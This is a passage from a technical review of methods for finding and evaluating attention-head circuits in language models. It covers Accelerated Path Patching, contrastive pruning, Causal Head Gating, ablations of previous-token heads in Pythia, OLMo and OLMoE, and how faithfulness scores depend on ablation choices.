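The first two steps require choosing a sparsity, the share of heads to remove. Andersen and colleagues prune more and more heads and look for sudden drops in performance, which suggest that they have just removed a head the task needs. They consider stopping before the first drop beyond a sparsity of 0.6, before the largest drop beyond 0.6, or at 0.75. They try every combination of these options for the two methods and choose the merged set with the best trade-off between performance and size.

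The last step automates the backward search from the logits that Wang and colleagues did by hand. Heads that pass a threshold join the circuit and become receivers in turn, until no new heads pass. If $x$ is the effect of patching one sender and $\bar x$ is the average over all senders, the sender passes when

$$|x| - |\bar x| > \left(K + \frac{2}{\sqrt{lH}}\right)\mathrm{SD}(x) ,$$

where $l$ is the sender's layer, $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $K$ is a constant between 1 and 2.5. At least one effect must also exceed a fixed minimum, or no sender joins the circuit for that receiver. The term with the square root makes the test stricter in early layers. In GPT-2 small, it adds 0.58 standard deviations in the first layer and 0.17 in the last. Previous-token heads tend to be in early layers, so this rule makes them harder to include.

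### Cost and final circuits

Andersen and colleagues compared the procedure with full path patching on five tasks in each of four models (two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5). The abstract gives the average reduction in the number of heads to search as 56%, but in the detailed results 56% is the smallest of the 20 reductions, and the average is 65%.

Pruning usually reduces computation by more than that. For each receiver, path patching tests all the earlier heads that are still candidates, so the amount of computation depends on the number of receivers times the number of candidates, and pruning can lower both. The abstract reports a speed-up of 59.63% to 93.27%. The upper figure matches the largest drop in arithmetic operations, a factor of 14.87, so the range probably refers to computation rather than running time. Measured running times showed a similar pattern.

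The final circuits restored 70.42% of the full model's logit difference on average, compared with 76.00% for full path patching. The 76.00% average seems to include some larger circuits from elsewhere in the paper. The circuits listed for this comparison average 74.60%, which would narrow the gap from 5.6 points to about 4.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

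| Task | Full path patching | Accelerated Path Patching | Heads in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 heads, 96.95% | 19 heads, 82.47% | 18 |
| Later year ("from 1873 to 18…") | 8 heads, 79.65% | 18 heads, 76.71% | 7 |
| Pronoun for a name | 5 heads, 74.74% | 5 heads, 74.61% | 4 |
| Completing a repeated name | 22 heads, 93.35% | 16 heads, 90.35% | 15 |
| Python documentation | 36 heads, 60.00% | 26 heads, 56.21% | 24 |

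The two circuits are almost the same for the pronoun task, but for the later-year task the accelerated search found a circuit more than twice as large that performed slightly worse. Full path patching doesn't reliably find the smallest circuit either. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 large, it found 73 heads that restored 73.94% of the logit difference, while the accelerated version found a subset of 23 that restored 79.65%.

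### Why a pruned head cannot come back

Path patching considers only the heads in the merged set, and no later step restores a discarded head, so the final circuit cannot include any head missing from that set. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the merged set contained 19 of the 21 heads that full path patching finds. The final circuit could not include the other two, even if they would have had large effects.

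The final circuit had only 18 of the 21, so path patching dropped one more that had survived pruning. The threshold may contribute to such losses, because removing heads with no effect can raise it. Suppose that 95 of 100 senders have no effect, four have an effect of 1 and one has an effect of 0.6. With $K = 2$ and no adjustment for the layer, the threshold is about 0.45, so all five pass. If pruning first removes 65 of the senders with no effect, the average and standard deviation of the remaining effects rise, which raises the threshold to 0.79, and the sender with an effect of 0.6 fails. Andersen and colleagues try several values of $K$, which can compensate for this, but a lower threshold may also let in other heads.

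Merging the two sets lowers the risk of losing heads early, because a head is removed only if both methods discard it. Ordinary FLAP can still keep a previous-token head that scores zero under Contrastive-FLAP. Merging doesn't help with a constant-output head, because it scores zero under FLAP and both versions of Contrastive-FLAP. Path patching wouldn't detect it either.

### Learning the mask

Other methods find the heads or connections to keep by optimisation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, does this for the connections between a model's components. For whole heads, Nam and colleagues multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. They adjust all the gates together by gradient descent so that the model predicts the text of a task as well as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because there is only one number to learn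 per head, the fit takes minutes even for models with billions of weights.

Each gate is the same kind of multiplier that Michel and colleagues used. They measured the slope of the loss with every multiplier set to 1. Causal Head Gating adjusts the gates during fitting, so the fit can account for how heads depend on each other. A gate that has nearly closed can in principle reopen if other gates change, whereas a head that Accelerated Path Patching has discarded cannot return.

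An open gate doesn't prove that a head is useful. If a head has no effect on the task, the loss gives its gate no reason to move. Nam and colleagues therefore add a weak pressure on all the gates and minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{h} \sigma^{-1}(G_h) .$$

The first term is the prediction loss, and $G_h$ is the gate of head $h$. The function $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the sigmoid, increases with the gate, and they limit its range so that the prediction loss dominates. After a fit with $\lambda = 0$, they continue from the same starting point twice. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates open and gives the values $G^+$, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them closed and gives $G^-$. Comparing the two values puts each head in one of three classes:

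| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | No change |

In one passage of the paper, the two gates in the irrelevance score are swapped. Under that formula, a perfectly irrelevant head would score 0 instead of 1, so the version in the table must be the intended one.

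Closing a gate completely is zero ablation, so this method can detect a head whose output never changes. The toy first-token head, for example, always adds 0.5 to the score of "Mary". Suppose that "run Mary run" and "run Alex run" are equally common and that the model chooses only between the two names. The other two heads give the right name a lead of 1.7. With the first-token head, the lead is 2.2 when "Mary" is right and 1.2 when "Alex" is right, for an average loss of 0.184. Without it, the loss is 0.168, so fitting the gates would tend to close this one, and the head would count as interfering. If "Mary" were always right, the loss would be 0.105 with the head and 0.168 without it, and the head would count as facilitating. The method gives the head a role in both cases, but which role depends on the set of prompts.

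### How well the gates hold up

Nam and colleagues tested the classes on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks in mathematics, syntax and common sense. They started from a model with its gates at $G^+$, ranked the heads by each score, and compared the results of setting a head's gate to 0 and to 1. Ablating facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, and ablating irrelevant heads changed little. Ablating interfering heads made the correct text more probable until no clearly interfering heads remained.

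This confirms that the scores predict what happens in the gated model. It is weaker evidence about the intact model, because the test starts from the fitted gates and changes heads the same way the fit did. A head might have a different effect when all the others are fully switched on.

A head's class can also vary between fits. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with 10 random seeds. In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on the syntax task in at least one fit, but only 1.2% did in all ten. Redundancy could produce this pattern, because if either of two heads is enough for a task, pressure to close gates will leave only one open, and which one may be random. A single fit would then label the other head irrelevant, even though the model would need it if the first were removed. Results were more stable for mathematics, where 38.3% of the same model's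 heads were facilitating in every fit.

The instability also affects the comparison with patching. Nam and colleagues used patching to find heads that matter for inferring a rule from examples, and these heads had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. The comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits. This is reasonable if several circuits can do the task, but a high score then shows only that a head was useful in at least one fitted model, not necessarily in all of them.

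This method also has a contrastive version, which looks for gates that preserve performance on one set of prompts and destroy it on another. It compares how closing the heads' gates affects predictions on the two sets, whereas Contrastive-FLAP compares the heads' outputs. Nam and colleagues used the contrastive version on simple word tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. They presented each task either with ten examples or with an instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth.

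When the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates meant to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy on the ten-example prompts only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy on the instruction prompts fell from 98% to 0%. Gates meant to preserve instruction following lowered accuracy on the ten-example prompts to 0%, as intended, but also lowered accuracy on the instruction prompts from 98% to 21%. The gates preserved the performance they were meant to preserve on three of the six tasks for instructions and on four for examples. The heads for the two kinds of prompt therefore seem to be separable for some tasks but probably overlap for others.

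## Whether task circuits need context-insensitive heads

Andersen and colleagues claim that some circuits depend on heads that are task-critical but context-insensitive. In their view, Contrastive-FLAP discards these heads because each behaves similarly on clean and corrupted prompts, while ordinary FLAP keeps them. Their evidence is that merging the two sets of surviving heads often improves performance. But the merged set is at least as large as either original set, and the extra heads could help for other reasons.

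### Ordinary, contrastive and merged sets

The comparison covers the same five tasks and four models as the tests of Accelerated Path Patching. To get reference circuits, Andersen and colleagues ran full path patching with several threshold settings and looked for the smallest circuit that restored about 75% of the model's logit difference. They then pruned each model in both ways and measured how much of the logit difference each set of heads restored when the outputs of all other heads came from the corrupted prompts.

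The table shows the results for GPT-2 small. The number in brackets is how many of the reference circuit's heads each set contains, calculated from the published recall (the share of reference heads that a set keeps).

| Task | Reference circuit | Ordinary pruning | Contrastive pruning | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 96.95%, 21 heads | 93.51%, 49 heads (17) | 67.34%, 22 heads (16) | 92.60%, 54 heads (19) |
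| Later year | 79.65%, 8 heads | 7.63%, 16 heads (3) | 69.38%, 31 heads (7) | 73.08%, 37 heads (7) |
| Pronoun for a name | 74.74%, 5 heads | 33.41%, 35 heads (3) | 32.44%, 29 heads (4) | 69.36%, 48 heads (5) |
| Completing a repeated name | 93.35%, 22 heads | 48.95%, 9 heads (3) | 89.39%, 45 heads (20) | 88.69%, 47 heads (20) |
| Python documentation | 64.61%, 46 heads | 36.33%, 23 heads | 69.39%, 52 heads (33) | 76.36%, 60 heads (35) |

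One number is missing because the printed recall for ordinary pruning on the documentation task, 36.33%, is probably a copying error. It is the same as the performance score and doesn't correspond to a whole number of heads.

The indirect-object task best fits the claim that task circuits need context-insensitive heads. The contrastive set restores 67.34% of the logit difference, and adding the heads from ordinary pruning raises the figure to 92.60%. For repeated names, the contrastive set is enough, and adding the two heads from ordinary pruning makes the result slightly worse. For pronouns, neither set does well alone, but the merged set restores 69.36%.

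Results in the other models are just as mixed. Across all 20 combinations of model and task, merging improved on the contrastive set by more than 10 percentage points in eight cases and by a smaller amount in another eight. In the remaining four, it made no difference or lowered the score. The largest gain was on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary pruning restored 2.02%, contrastive pruning 21.27% and the merged set 70.92%.

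On the indirect-object task, the merged set has 32 heads from ordinary pruning that the contrastive set lacks, but only three of them are in the reference circuit. Over the five tasks in GPT-2 small, ordinary pruning made 67 such additions, of which six were reference heads. If the reference circuits correctly identify the task-critical heads, only these six additions in that model could support the claim.

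The gains don't depend only on reference heads, either. On the later-year task, ordinary pruning added six heads that aren't in the reference circuit, and performance still rose from 69.38% to 73.08%. Andersen and colleagues didn't test the three reference heads separately on the indirect-object task, so the 25-point gain there could also come partly from the 29 added heads that aren't in the reference circuit.

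### How soon each method loses the reference heads

Andersen and colleagues also compared the two rankings in GPT-2 small across all levels of sparsity. They used a half-life, which is the sparsity at which a method has removed half of the reference heads. A higher half-life means that the method removes these heads later.

| Task | Ordinary pruning | Contrastive pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.92 | 0.90 |
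| Later year | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Pronoun for a name | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Completing a repeated name | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Python documentation | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Only the indirect-object task favours ordinary pruning, by about three heads. Ordinary pruning has lost half of the reference circuit when about 12 heads are left, and contrastive pruning when about 14 are left. Both values are close to the maximum, because half of a 21-head circuit is 7% of the model's heads, so no ranking could have a half-life much above 0.92. The methods differ much more clearly on repeated names, where ordinary pruning removes its first reference head at a sparsity of 0.13 and contrastive pruning at 0.57.

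The half-life for pronouns doesn't fit the main results. It implies that ordinary pruning removes half of the five reference heads by a sparsity of 0.70, but the 35-head set in the first table still contains three of them at a sparsity of 0.76. The two analyses may have used different samples or reference circuits.

A half-life also doesn't show which heads a method loses. Contrastive pruning could discard every previous-token head early and still have a high half-life, as long as it kept most of the other reference heads.

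### Larger sets usually score higher

On the indirect-object task, the ordinary set has 49 heads, including 17 reference heads, and the contrastive set has 22, including 16. Because ordinary pruning ranks the heads, a 22-head set from it would be a subset of the 49. That smaller set could contain at most one more reference head than the contrastive set, and might well contain fewer.

Size could plausibly explain the other results too. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the larger of the two sets performed better. Ordinary pruning beat contrastive pruning seven times, each time with more heads. Both exceptions favour contrastive pruning. For pronouns in GPT-2 large, for example, it restored 98.17% with 179 heads, while ordinary pruning restored 68.15% with 244.

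Adding heads tends to help because each added head gets back its output from the clean prompt. With every head in the set, performance is 100% by definition. Performance doesn't rise steadily, because some heads make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can score above 100%. A 46-head circuit found by path patching scored 110.84% on the indirect-object task. A few heads can also make a large difference. Two other path-patching circuits for this task, with 19 and 23 heads, scored 52.50% and 94.16%.

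A fair test would compare three additions to the contrastive set: 32 heads from ordinary pruning, the next 32 heads in the contrastive ranking, and 32 random heads. Andersen and colleagues report no such control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a similar one for a set of components, including heads, that several circuits share. Ablating this set did much more damage than ablating random components of equal capacity, so its size alone doesn't explain the effect.

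The scores also need a baseline for a circuit with no heads. In the repeated-name task, the model has to complete "Cl" with "aire", and the wrong answer is "istan". Ablating heads doesn't remove the token "Cl", which still reaches the output through the rest of the model and probably makes "aire" more likely than "istan". An empty circuit could therefore score well above zero. This may be why ordinary pruning's nine-head set and an eight-head circuit from path patching both score exactly 48.95%. But on the later-year task in Qwen2.5-7B, several circuits of about eight heads score around −40%. Without a baseline for each task, it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from the heads.

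### What contrastive pruning lost

Even if three or four missing heads explain a drop in performance, they may not be context-insensitive. Andersen and colleagues don't identify the heads that contrastive pruning left out or measure whether their attention patterns stay fixed. They infer that these heads are context-insensitive from how the method is supposed to work. But the toy examples showed that contrastive pruning can give a previous-token head a high score when the names change, and can give a context-sensitive head a low one.

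Some of their own results suggest that contrastive pruning did keep previous-token heads. On the indirect-object task, they compared the types of heads in the contrastive set and the reference circuit, and found every type in the contrastive set. If these types included previous-token heads, contrastive pruning kept at least some of them, though it may have lost others.

The pronoun task is a direct counterexample. In a separate experiment, Andersen and colleagues looked for the smallest pruned set that performed about as well as path patching. Contrastive pruning reached 74.78% with 38 heads, including all five reference heads, while the merged set restored only 69.36% with 48. Keeping nine more heads from the contrastive ranking improved performance by about 42 points, whereas merging added 19 heads and improved it by 37 points.

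The 29-head contrastive set lacks one reference head that the 38-head set contains. If the two experiments used the same ranking, that head ranked between 30th and 38th out of 144, so its score was not negligible. The gain from merging on this task therefore doesn't depend on any head that contrastive pruning can't find.

The same experiment covered the other four tasks, but the paper gives only averages across all the tasks. Contrastive pruning kept 32% of GPT-2 small's heads (about 46) to perform about as well as path patching, while ordinary pruning kept 55% (about 79). Their average recall was almost the same, at 86.17% and 86.61%. The merged sets in the first table have 49 heads on average, so contrastive pruning alone seems to need no more heads than merging does. Merging could still be better on an individual task, and the indirect-object task is the most likely candidate.

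The 22-head contrastive set may also have scored low because Andersen and colleagues chose its cut-off to give a good merged set. A small contrastive set is a good choice if ordinary pruning supplies the remaining heads, even if it performs badly alone.

### Removing previous-token heads from larger models

Identifying heads by their attention patterns and then removing them is more informative. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) did this for four tasks in three language models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Each uses about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE has 7 billion in total, but as a mixture-of-experts model it sends each token through only 8 of the 64 feed-forward networks in each layer.

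Xu's previous-token sets contain the heads that attend most selectively to the preceding token. There are eight in Pythia, nine in OLMo and eight in OLMoE, according to Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. For the indirect-object task, Xu also removed the five heads that most resembled name movers, the five that most resembled S-inhibition heads, and induction heads. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of prompts on which the model ranked the right name first among all tokens.

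| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

When Xu removes the previous-token heads, Pythia fails the task almost completely, but the other two models become more accurate. All three models rank the right name above the other name on at least 99.6% of prompts, so they can choose between the names equally well while depending on different heads.

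Removing the eight heads from Pythia hurt accuracy much more on some of Xu's other tasks than on others, which is evidence that the collapse didn't simply come from damage to the whole model. On a version of the later-year task, accuracy stayed at 99.6% after the same eight heads were removed. It fell by 5.8 points on recalling which person lives in which city, and by 28 points on continuing sequences such as the days of the week.

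The previous-token heads also seem to play a different role in Pythia than in GPT-2 small, where they contribute through induction heads. Removing the three induction heads in Xu's set lowers Pythia's accuracy on the indirect-object task by only 1 point. In the companion paper, removing the same three lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens from 4.05% to 0.25%, which suggests that they do most of the model's induction, though weaker induction heads might still carry the signal. The previous-token heads probably affect the indirect-object task mainly by another route, which Xu doesn't trace.

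Name movers and S-inhibition heads are context-sensitive because they must find a particular name wherever it occurs. In Pythia, removing both sets together lowered accuracy by 53 points and the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The task therefore also needs context-sensitive heads, even in the model where previous-token heads have the largest effect.

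The increases in accuracy are harder to interpret. On about 41% of prompts, OLMoE gives its highest score to a function word or punctuation mark rather than to either name. Removing the previous-token heads may raise accuracy by making those tokens less likely, without improving the choice between the names. The logit difference would help show whether that choice improved, but Xu reports only accuracy for this ablation. The two measures don't always change together. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy but lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

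Xu used random controls for several of the other sets. For S-inhibition heads, Xu drew ten random sets of the same size from the same layers. Removing these lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 points in Pythia and 6.6 in OLMo, much less than the 33 and 32 points lost by removing the S-inhibition heads. In OLMoE, removing the random sets lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, while removing the S-inhibition heads raised it slightly. Xu describes the effect of removing Pythia's previous-token heads as far above its control, but gives no control values for that set.

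The type of ablation is also uncertain. The paper describes mean ablation, while the companion paper that introduced the procedure describes setting the heads' outputs to zero. If Xu used zeros in both, some of the damage could come from removing the constant part of the heads' output.

### Previous-token heads in OLMoE

Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads improved its performance on the indirect-object task but lowered accuracy more than any other ablation on the remaining three tasks.

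| Task | Accuracy with all heads | Previous-token heads removed | Five task-specific heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 99.6% | −6.0 | −4.6 |
| Next item in a sequence | 76.3% | −57.6 | −1.7 |
| City where a person lives | 91.0% | −37.6 | −9.2 |

On the later-year task, removing the previous-token heads has only a slightly larger effect than removing the task-specific ones, and it removes eight heads rather than five. Measured by logit difference, the task-specific heads have the larger effect, with a drop of 2.33 when they are removed, compared with 2.21 for the previous-token heads.

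The differences on the other two tasks are much larger and are good evidence that OLMoE relies on its previous-token heads there. They don't show that context-insensitive heads matter more than context-sensitive ones, because the task-specific sets aren't reliable examples of context-sensitive heads. For sequences, Xu picked the heads with the most attention to the current item, which could include a context-insensitive head that always attends to its own position. The later-year prompts all use one template, so the year is always at the same position, and a head could attend to it based on position alone.

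The task-specific sets may also have missed the heads that matter for the task. For sequences in OLMoE, removing five random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 21.3 points on average, much more than removing the selected ones. The random results varied widely, partly because removing any five heads from the first layer can lower accuracy a lot.

Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build many tasks on previous-token heads, perhaps because sending tokens to different experts requires a stable way of passing information between positions. OLMoE is the only such model in the study, so Xu proposes testing the idea on others, such as Mixtral and DBRX. Xu also notes that the dense model OLMo depends most on previous-token heads for the task about cities, where removing them lowered accuracy by 32.0 points and removing the task-specific heads lowered it by 26.6.

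Chance in training could also explain differences between the three models, since Xu tested only one trained copy of each. In the companion paper, Xu trained a small model six times with different random seeds, and the copies used different sets of heads for the same code-word task. The important heads were all in the first layer in one copy but included heads in the last two layers in another. It is unknown whether a task's reliance on previous-token heads also varies between training runs.

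*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) finds more regularity. In models of different sizes, name movers and other known head types emerged at similar points in training. The algorithm for the indirect-object task often stayed the same while the individual components changed. This is compatible with Xu's results, because the same type of head can exist in several models and contribute different amounts in each. Xu found heads with the name-mover pattern in all three models, but removing them lowered accuracy in only two.

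### Why GPT-2 appears to fail the task

Xu also states that GPT-2 small can't solve the indirect-object task. Xu reports an accuracy of 13%, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on only 57% of prompts. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small did so 99.3% of the time. If Xu were right, the best-known circuit in a language model would explain an ability that the model doesn't have.

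The prompts are unlikely to be the cause, because Xu's prompts are very similar to those in the original study. Xu's prompts have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the two names appear equally often in either order.

The models probably differ. The companion paper lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a model from nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's open training code, trained on FineWeb web text. It has the same size and basic design as OpenAI's GPT-2 small but different weights. The later paper uses the same label in its results, so it most likely tested the same model. If so, the model's failure would show that a model of this size can lack the ability, but not that OpenAI's model lacks it. Xu's comparison would also leave out the model in which Wang and colleagues found their circuit.

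### Some circuits, but not all

There is good evidence that some circuits use context-insensitive heads, though most of it comes from sources other than the pruning results. In both GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, performance on the indirect-object task depends heavily on previous-token heads.

Induction is another example. In the companion paper, Xu removed the previous-token heads from the three larger models and tested them on random text with a repeated token. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0% in Pythia, from 1.00% to 0% in OLMo and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE, as expected from the usual induction mechanism.

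The controls for this experiment are weaker than they look. The paper gives the same figures for random heads here (4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30%) as it does for the smaller induction sets of three or four heads. Xu probably reused them, in which case no random set matched the eight or nine previous-token heads in number. The effect of removing random heads can also vary widely. In another test in Pythia, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36.05% across nine random sets. The case for induction therefore rests on the known mechanism and the agreement between models as well as on these controls.

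The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that every circuit needs previous-token heads. Removing Pythia's eight most selective previous-token heads didn't change its accuracy on the later-year task, and removing OLMo's nine lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. The task could still depend on other context-insensitive heads, such as those that attend to the current position or to the first token. Xu classifies more than half of Pythia's heads as first-token heads, and no experiment here removed all of them.

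Which kind of head matters more also varies from model to model, even for the same task, and can depend on the number of heads removed and on whether researchers measure accuracy or the logit difference. For induction, the comparison isn't very meaningful, because the two kinds of head work in sequence. In Pythia, removing either kind almost eliminates induction, so the model needs both.

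## How faithful a circuit is when the rest of the model is ablated

A faithfulness test ablates everything outside a proposed circuit and measures how well the circuit performs alone. This differs from removing a few heads from an intact model, which shows whether their loss affects performance. The faithfulness score depends on what replaces the ablated heads and on how the researcher converts the remaining performance into a percentage.

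### Two ways to calculate the score

Let $m(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model, $m(C)$ that of the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with every head ablated. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, give the usual score as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

The normalized faithfulness score is 0 for a circuit with no heads and 1 for the full model. A simpler score is the ratio $m(C)/m(M)$, the circuit's performance divided by the full model's. The 87% that Wang and colleagues report for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is this ratio.

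The two faithfulness scores differ if the model still gives one answer a higher probability than the other with all its heads ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the model without heads 2. The plain ratio is 3/4, or 75%. The usual score first subtracts the 2 points that don't depend on the heads, which gives (3 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 50%.

When the replacement values come from corrupted prompts, the baseline can be either the model's score on the corrupted prompt or its score on the clean prompt with every head's output replaced by its corrupted output. These scores can differ because in the second case the feed-forward blocks still receive the clean words. Andersen and colleagues subtract the corrupted run when they define the logit difference, but they describe a circuit's performance only as the percentage of the original logit difference that it restores. It is therefore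 unclear which formula their percentages follow.

### The score of the toy circuit

On the clean prompt "run Mary run", the three toy heads from earlier raise the lead of "Mary" over "Alex" by 0.9 (previous-token head), 0.8 (induction head) and 0.5 (first-token head), so the full model scores 2.2. On the corrupted prompt, "run Alex fast", they contribute −0.9, 0 and 0.5, for a total of −0.4. The table shows the scores of different circuits on the clean prompt.

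| Heads in the circuit | Score, others corrupted | Plain ratio | Usual score | Score, others zeroed | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | −18% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Previous-token head | 1.4 | 64% | 69% | 0.9 | 41% |
| Induction head | 0.4 | 18% | 31% | 0.8 | 36% |
| Both | 2.2 | 100% | 100% | 1.7 | 77% |

The two-head circuit gets 100% by either formula when the first-token head, which is outside the circuit, has its corrupted output, because that head writes the same vector on both prompts. Zeroing the head instead lowers the score to 1.7, or 77%, so the circuit relies on it in a way the 100% doesn't reflect.

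The 100% is still correct for the difference between the clean and the corrupted prompt. The two heads account for all 2.6 of that difference, with 1.8 from the previous-token head and 0.8 from the induction head. They don't account for the entire lead of 2.2 on the clean prompt, which a faithfulness score from corrupted prompts doesn't measure.

### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together define an ablation.

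| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and feed-forward blocks, neurons, or learned features |
| Scope of a replacement | A part's whole output, only what it sends to one other part (an edge), or a whole path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, a value from another prompt, or a value from a run with added noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those where the circuit doesn't use the part |
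| Direction | Uninformative values in a clean run, or clean values in a corrupted run |
| Parts to replace | The circuit, or everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two made all six choices the same way. The last two choices determine what counts as success. In a clean run, ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve performance, while ablating the circuit should destroy it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean outputs should bring performance back.

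Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The original 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads, except at the positions where the circuit uses them. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores, with a median well above 100%. Using values from single prompts gave lower scores than using means, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Averaging over more prompts raised the score. When "John" is the repeated name, the score was higher for sentences that start with "John and Mary" than for sentences that start with "Mary and John".

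Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher figures. For example, suppose the full model scores 4 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios (75% and 1,000%) is 538%.

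Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero. These extremes are a good reason for averaging over prompts before computing the score, as Wang and colleagues did. But even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the extremes don't explain all of the spread.

This doesn't make the 87% wrong for the method that produced it, but Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads at particular positions. A test that ablates edges at those positions matches their description better, and it gave a median well above 100%.

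The Python documentation task gave similar results in a small model with four attention layers. The researchers who found that circuit specified its edges and token positions, but their test used neither. They replaced the outputs of whole heads at every position with values from other prompts and counted how often the model ranked the right answer first. When Miller and colleagues tested the circuit at its specified positions, the scores fell sharply for both whole heads and edges, which suggests that the model does important computation at positions outside the circuit. For edges, mean ablation gave much higher scores than replacement with values from other prompts.

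In a third case, the replacement values supplied a wrong answer. The task was to name an athlete's sport from three options. Mean-ablating all of Pythia 2.8B gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing the means with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gave 0%, and the proposed circuit also scored 0% when the rest of the model had such values. The circuit was proposed only to locate where the model recalls the sport, so this result doesn't refute the proposal.

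### When the correct circuit is known

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler rather than from training, so the algorithm is known exactly. One of these models calculates, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in its second layer needs the position of each token. This information comes from the input and is the same for every text of a given length.

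The edge that carries the positions is part of the circuit under zero ablation, because removing it destroys that information. But replacing its output with the output from another prompt changes nothing, so under that ablation the circuit doesn't need the edge. This is an example of constant output in a model where nobody disputes what the parts do.

An earlier study tested three search methods that replace values with those from other prompts, but judged them against the edges required under zero ablation. The methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the edges required under the matching type of ablation, and made all three search over edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

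Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the best circuit for a task. For the task of identifying indirect objects, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to study how the model picks the right name. The choice of prompts used to compute the mean matters, because an average over ordinary web text would also remove the signal that a name should come next.

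This is a good defence of ablation scores when different methods answer different questions, as in the compiled model. It works less well for choices that have nothing to do with the question, such as how many prompts go into a mean or whether to average before dividing. Researchers have to agree on those choices for their scores to be comparable.

### What later benchmarks settled

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, standardises part of the procedure. It separates two aims that a single faithfulness score mixes: finding parts that help the model perform the task, and finding a circuit that behaves like the model. It also scores each method over a range of circuit sizes, so that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's edges, the two scores are

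$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

The first is the circuit performance ratio, where higher is better. The second is the circuit-model distance, where 0 is best. The benchmark approximates the integrals by measuring $f$ at a few sizes.

The two scores can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits have faithfulness 0.5, 1.3, 1.2 and 1 at four equally spaced sizes, and another's have 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 1. The first method has the better performance ratio (1.00 compared with 0.85), but the second has the better distance (0.15 compared with 0.25). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, suggests using the distance to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour and the performance ratio to find circuits that do the task well. But one combination of methods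 had the best result on both scores, according to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025).

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the distance score penalises a method for correctly finding parts with a strong negative effect. The method ranks these parts highly and includes them in its circuits, which lowers $f$ and increases the distance. The reply is that a small circuit made up mostly of these parts doesn't behave like the model, even if each part belongs in a full explanation. The penalty should shrink as the circuit grows to include the parts that support the answer.

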